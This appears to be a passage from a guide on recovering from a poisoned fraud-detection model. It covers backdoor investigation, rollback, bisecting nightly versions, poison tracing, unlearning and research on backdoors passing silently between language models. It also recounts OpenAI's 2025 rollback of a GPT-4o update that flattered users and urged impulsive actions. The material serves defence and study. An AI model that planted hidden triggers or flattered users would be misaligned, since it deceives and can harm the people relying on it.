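The replay takes minutes, so it can identify many serving faults within the scorer's 90-minute RTO. The comparison on recent payments may take days, because customers have not yet reported most of the fraud in them. The company can use its simple fraud rules in the meantime.

To investigate a possible backdoor in a fraud-detection model, engineers take a fraudulent payment that the model missed and change one detail at a time. Suppose deleting the payment reference raises the fraud score from 4 to 91 out of 100, while an older version of the model gives about 90 with or without the reference. The current version has learned to treat that reference as a sign that a payment is legitimate. If the older version also gives the original payment a low score, it is more likely that criminals have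 found a new way to disguise fraud, or that the poisoning happened before that version was trained.

The training records can then help distinguish an attack from an accident. If 300 payments with that reference came from 12 accounts opened in the same week, somebody probably planted them. If they came from a large shop whose customers rarely commit fraud, the scorer may have learned a shortcut from honest data, and criminals may have discovered it later. Both problems need fixing, but only planted payments also require a search for other poisoned data and for a clean version of the scorer to restore.

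The company can send the same test questions to the same model through another cloud platform, since it cannot run its rented assistant on a clean machine. Two of the three faults in 2025 affected only Anthropic's own service, so a better score elsewhere would point to a serving fault. The company should also retry the questions with last month's instructions and help articles. If the answers are still worse, it should send the provider the dated scores and some examples.

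## Rolling back and rebuilding a poisoned model

Once the payments company has good evidence that someone poisoned its fraud scorer, it has to put a clean model into service, preserve the evidence, and avoid training the next version on the same poisoned data.

### The order of work

1. Stop retraining, stop adding new training data and pause automatic deletion. Otherwise tonight's training run will produce another poisoned version, and tonight's clean-up may delete the last clean copy of the data.
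2. Copy the suspect model, its training data and its logs to locked storage. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making such copies, including the weights and any search index, before containing the attack.
3. Move to a fallback or an earlier version.
4. Find out when the corruption began.
5. Remove or correct the bad data, and close the route by which it got in.
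6. Rebuild the model from a clean starting point.
7. Test the rebuilt model, including with the original attack.
8. Release it in stages and monitor it more closely than usual.

The company should protect customers without waiting for the investigation. The scorer's RTO is 90 minutes, so the engineer on duty can switch to the simple fraud rules at once and choose an earlier version of the scorer later. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team gives advice. With only 90 minutes to restore service, the company should get that legal advice while writing the plan.

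The NSA guidance recommends preparing automated rollbacks to the last known-good state, with a person involved as a safeguard. Automated rollback works well for a faulty release that is an hour old. After a slow poisoning, though, yesterday's version is probably poisoned too, so automatically restoring it would not fix the problem.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had made it noticeably more sycophantic because of a training error, not an attack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

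| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| 26–27 April | Staff monitored early use and feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | It began a full rollback to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

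The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. An organisation that bases its RTO on how long a weights file takes to load could badly underestimate the time it needs.

Some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' response, a decision it later said was "the wrong call". None of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

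OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial when considered alone, had together caused the model's sycophancy. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Willison (2025) had found the company's first explanation thin, but compared the later one to a good outage postmortem.

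OpenAI knew which release had caused the trouble and could roll back to the version in use a few days earlier. The payments company releases a new fraud scorer every night, and its release log doesn't show which one was the first trained on planted payments.

### Finding a known-good version

Suppose the company has a version it knows is clean, followed by 64 nightly versions, the last of which is bad. Its engineers can test for the fault by adding the suspicious payment reference to 100 past frauds and checking whether the fraud scores collapse.

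They start with version 32. If it fails, the first bad version is somewhere from 1 to 32. If it passes, the first bad version is from 33 to 64. Each further test halves the range, from 32 candidates to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so six tests are enough. At ten minutes per test, the search takes an hour, while testing all 64 versions one after another would take more than ten hours.

Halving works only if every version after the first bad one has the same fault. If the scorer trains on the last 90 days of payments, old poison eventually drops out of the data, so a version that passes may come after bad ones. The test also has to be reliable. If it gives the right result 95% of the time, all six results will be right only 74% of the time. Running each test on three different sets of frauds and taking the majority result raises the 74% to 96%, if the errors are independent.

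Even a perfect search finds only the first version that shows a fault, and poison can build up before it has any effect. In the study by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. An attacker who adds ten payments a day might need weeks to produce a detectable fault, and the versions from those weeks would pass the test. The company should therefore use the search to narrow down the dates, then check the training records for the first suspicious payment.

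If no test reveals the fault, the choice of version depends entirely on those records. Suppose the planted payments came from 12 accounts and began 45 days ago. The accounts had been making other small payments for up to nine days before that, and nobody can tell whether those were harmless. The newest version that predates all 12 accounts is 55 days old. The next nine versions may be clean, but the company has no evidence of it, so it restores the 55-day-old one.

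### What else has to go back

| Item | Why it may be unsafe | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and filters | Staff may have adjusted them to suit the poisoned model | Restore the set stored with the chosen version |
| Search index | It may contain planted documents | Remove the documents and rebuild the embeddings |
| An agent's stored memory | It may contain planted instructions | Reset it, or delete the affected entries |
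| Feedback and labels | The poisoned model influenced them | Check them again before training |
| Models trained on its answers | They may have learned the same fault | Find them through the training records and test or replace them |

The labels are easy to overlook. The poisoned scorer let some frauds through, and the unreported ones are now labeled "honest". If the company restores the old scorer but resumes training on those records, the scorer will learn the backdoor again. Microsoft advises treating data that a model collects in service as new and unchecked.

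A model trained on another model's answers can pick up a fault even when the answers look harmless. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, researchers told a language model to reply only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists and 100,000 ordinary ones. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

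The paper cites other research in which backdoors spread the same way and filtering the content did not reliably stop them. This hidden transfer requires both models to start from the same weights. A copy built on a different model is therefore less exposed, although it can still learn mistakes visible in the answers.

### A fraud scorer that is 55 days out of date

The company now has a clean scorer, but its RPO is seven days. The restored version has never seen the last eight weeks of fraud. Its engineers compare the options by running each on recent payments whose outcomes they know, with these illustrative results:

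| Option | Ready after | Fraud caught, by value | Extra cost per hour | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55-day-old version alone | 1 hour | 62% | $11,000 | Misses new kinds of fraud |
| 55-day-old version plus the fraud rules | 1 hour | 76% | $4,000 | Misses some new kinds of fraud |
| Poisoned version, with payment references hidden from it | 30 minutes | 85% | $500 | A second trigger that nobody has found |
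| Version retrained without the suspect data | 5 days | 84% | Almost none | Poison left in the data |

The old scorer alone would do slightly worse than the simple rules, which cost $10,000 an hour in extra fraud. Together they reach 76%, which is much better but still below the 80% minimum, so the service has not recovered. Running both would cost $4,000 an hour, and the company would reach its $60,000 limit for one outage after 15 hours. Waiting five days for the retrained version would cost $480,000.

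Keeping the poisoned version looks much cheaper. If its only trigger is a payment reference, hiding that field disables the backdoor, and the $500 pays for staff to check some payments by hand. But suppose the attacker planted a second trigger that would cost $15,000 an hour. The poisoned version would then be the cheaper choice only if the chance of this were below

(4,000 − 500) / 15,000 ≈ 23%

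Nobody can estimate that chance well, and an attacker whose first trigger stops working has every reason to use another.

The company could instead run both versions and block a payment if either one flags it. A second trigger would lower the poisoned version's score but should leave the old version's score unchanged. The poisoned version could block extra payments, but it could not approve one that the old version rejects. Running both versions also blocks more honest payments, so the company has to make each less strict to stay under its 1% limit. If the two together still catch 81% of fraud, the service meets its minimum and the extra fraud costs about $2,000 an hour, half as much as using the old version with the rules.

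This arrangement is reasonable only if the attacker got in through the training data. If an intruder may have altered the model file or the code around it, the company should not run the poisoned version at all.

Before retraining the scorer, the company has to decide how much data to leave out. Excluding everything from the last 55 days would make the new scorer as outdated as the restored one, but excluding only the 300 known planted payments would leave in any that nobody has found. A reasonable compromise is to exclude all payments from accounts opened in the last 55 days, except confirmed frauds. If those accounts make 4% of payments, the scorer can still learn from 96% of the recent data. Staff also have to correct the labels of frauds that got through because of the backdoor.

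### Tracing the poison from one bad answer

Investigators can also work backwards from a fraud that the scorer missed. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, describe a method that needs the model, all its training data and one input that triggered the attack:

1. The program estimates how the model would change if it had not learned from each training example. It then sorts the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
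2. It trains a copy of the model to forget one cluster while remembering the rest.
3. It gives the copy the attack input. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the forgotten cluster was innocent, and the program sets it aside.
4. It divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it cannot remove any more.

In symbols, a cluster is innocent if

ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*) ≤ ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*)

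where *x* is the attack input, *y* the wrong answer, *F* the original model, *F*⁻ the copy, and ℓ an error that grows as the model becomes less confident in *y*. Removing innocent data does not weaken the attack, but removing the poison does.

The researchers tested the method on six kinds of attack against image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The average run took between 2 and 209 minutes, depending on the dataset. For one attack, removing the poisoned examples that the method had missed lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

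The payments company should expect worse results. Three of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data by default, while 300 payments are a tiny fraction of the scorer's training data. Honest payments also far outnumber frauds, and *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the method performs less well on unbalanced data. The method also traces only the attack that someone has observed, so a separate backdoor would remain. The company can therefore use it to find more suspect data, but can't conclude that the rest is clean.

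### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training examples from a finished model with much less computing than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. They used an image classifier and a small language model, GPT-2, trained to judge film reviews.

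No method matched retraining across the attacks. The simplest one continues training the model on the clean data. Against an attack meant to lower overall accuracy, it raised the image classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But it generally failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, even though the model's overall accuracy stayed competitive, so a good test score can be misleading.

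The researchers suggest two reasons, which they tested on simpler models. First, poisoned examples move a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more training. Second, poisoned examples move the weights in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on an image classifier and also found that its success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

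Owners usually know about only some of the poisoned data, which makes the model harder to repair. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* addresses the case where a developer has found a small share of the bad data and wants to keep the model running. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) propose a method for this case that reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with the older method it builds on. They point out that retraining fails here too, because any undiscovered poison puts the trigger back into the new model.

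### Training in separable parts

An owner can reduce the computation needed for later repairs by dividing the training data into, for example, ten parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. If one part turns out to contain poison, the owner retrains only that part's model, because the other nine were not trained on the poisoned data. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite 2021 work by Lucas Bourtoule and others as an example of exact unlearning, which removes the data's influence completely.

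The benefit depends on how the owner divides the data. If the payments company assigned accounts to ten parts at random, the 12 bad accounts would on average affect

10 × (1 − 0.9¹²) ≈ 7.2 parts

and the company would have to retrain most of the system. If it grouped accounts by the week they opened, all 12 would be in the same part. But each small model would then see fewer frauds and only one generation of customers, so the scorer might be less accurate every day in return for an easier recovery. For a model that the company already retrains every night, that is probably a bad trade. It could make more sense for one that takes weeks to train.

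### Why adding clean data is not a repair

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor instead of diluting it. In the experiment with German answers, a model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. It learned to do so only after the researchers mixed in clean lists, and answered in German more often as they added more.

*Homeopathic Learning* explains the effect with a simple formula for the share *L* of the behaviour that the model learns:

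*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *qn*꜀)]

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, the formula gives:

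| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 150 | 100,000 | 9% |

So adding clean data strengthens the backdoor, and removing poisoned data weakens it. The formula is only a rough guide. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn to answer Michael in German.

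The effect also occurs outside language models. The researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using data that included 500 images with a white patch in the corner that they had labelled as sevens. They tested it on patched images of digits that they had never poisoned, and it classified 9.8% of them as sevens. That rate rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits they had poisoned. Adding the same number of clean images of the other digits lowered the rate to 6.2%.

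That is a warning for a company that removes some planted payments and then retrains on a larger set of similar honest ones. The language experiments used only two small models, nearly always trained with adapters, so the size of the effect in other systems is unknown. When the researchers removed the names from the number-list prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. As a similar precaution, the payments company can delete the payment reference from its training data, though this works only for a trigger it knows about.

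Further fine-tuning on good examples has a similar weakness. The paper cites research in which this fine-tuning stopped a model misbehaving on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training.

An owner can therefore be confident that the poison is gone only after retraining from weights that predate it, on data that also predates it or for which there is good evidence that it is clean. If the poison got in during fine-tuning, the owner can usually afford to repeat the fine-tuning from the original model. If the payments company finds a backdoor in the open-weight model it downloaded as a fallback, it should switch to a different model because it cannot retrain that one from scratch.

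### Returning the model to service

A rebuilt model does not have to resist the attack every time. In *TraceGuard* (2026), researchers retrained models after removing every poisoned example, and the attacks still succeeded between about 0.1% and 5.6% of the time. Clean models make mistakes too, so the company should compare the rebuilt scorer with the clean 55-day-old one. It can return the rebuilt scorer to service when:

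- it catches at least 80% of fraud by value and wrongly blocks no more than 1% of honest payments
- it scores the frauds used in the attack about as high as the clean version does
- adding the suspicious reference to 300 other frauds lowers none of their scores noticeably
- the company has closed the route by which the poison got in
- someone who did not rebuild the scorer has approved the release.

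If the reference disguises none of the 300 frauds, the company can be about 95% confident that it would disguise fewer than 1% of similar ones. Under the NSA guidance, an organisation should also fully evaluate the accuracy, performance and security of any new version before deploying it.

The company first runs the rebuilt scorer on copies of live payments for two days, then uses it to decide 5% of payments, then half, then all. If a backdoor that would cost $15,000 an hour at full use has survived, it costs $750 an hour at the 5% stage. Customers' fraud reports come too late to guide these steps, so staff should review payments for which the rebuilt and restored versions give different results. The company should keep the restored version ready for at least eight weeks, by which time customers will have reported most of the frauds from the first days.

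Nightly retraining resumes last. The company could keep honest-looking payments from new accounts out of the training data until the accounts are 60 days old. A patient attacker could still influence the scorer, but would first have to keep the accounts open and unnoticed for those 60 days.
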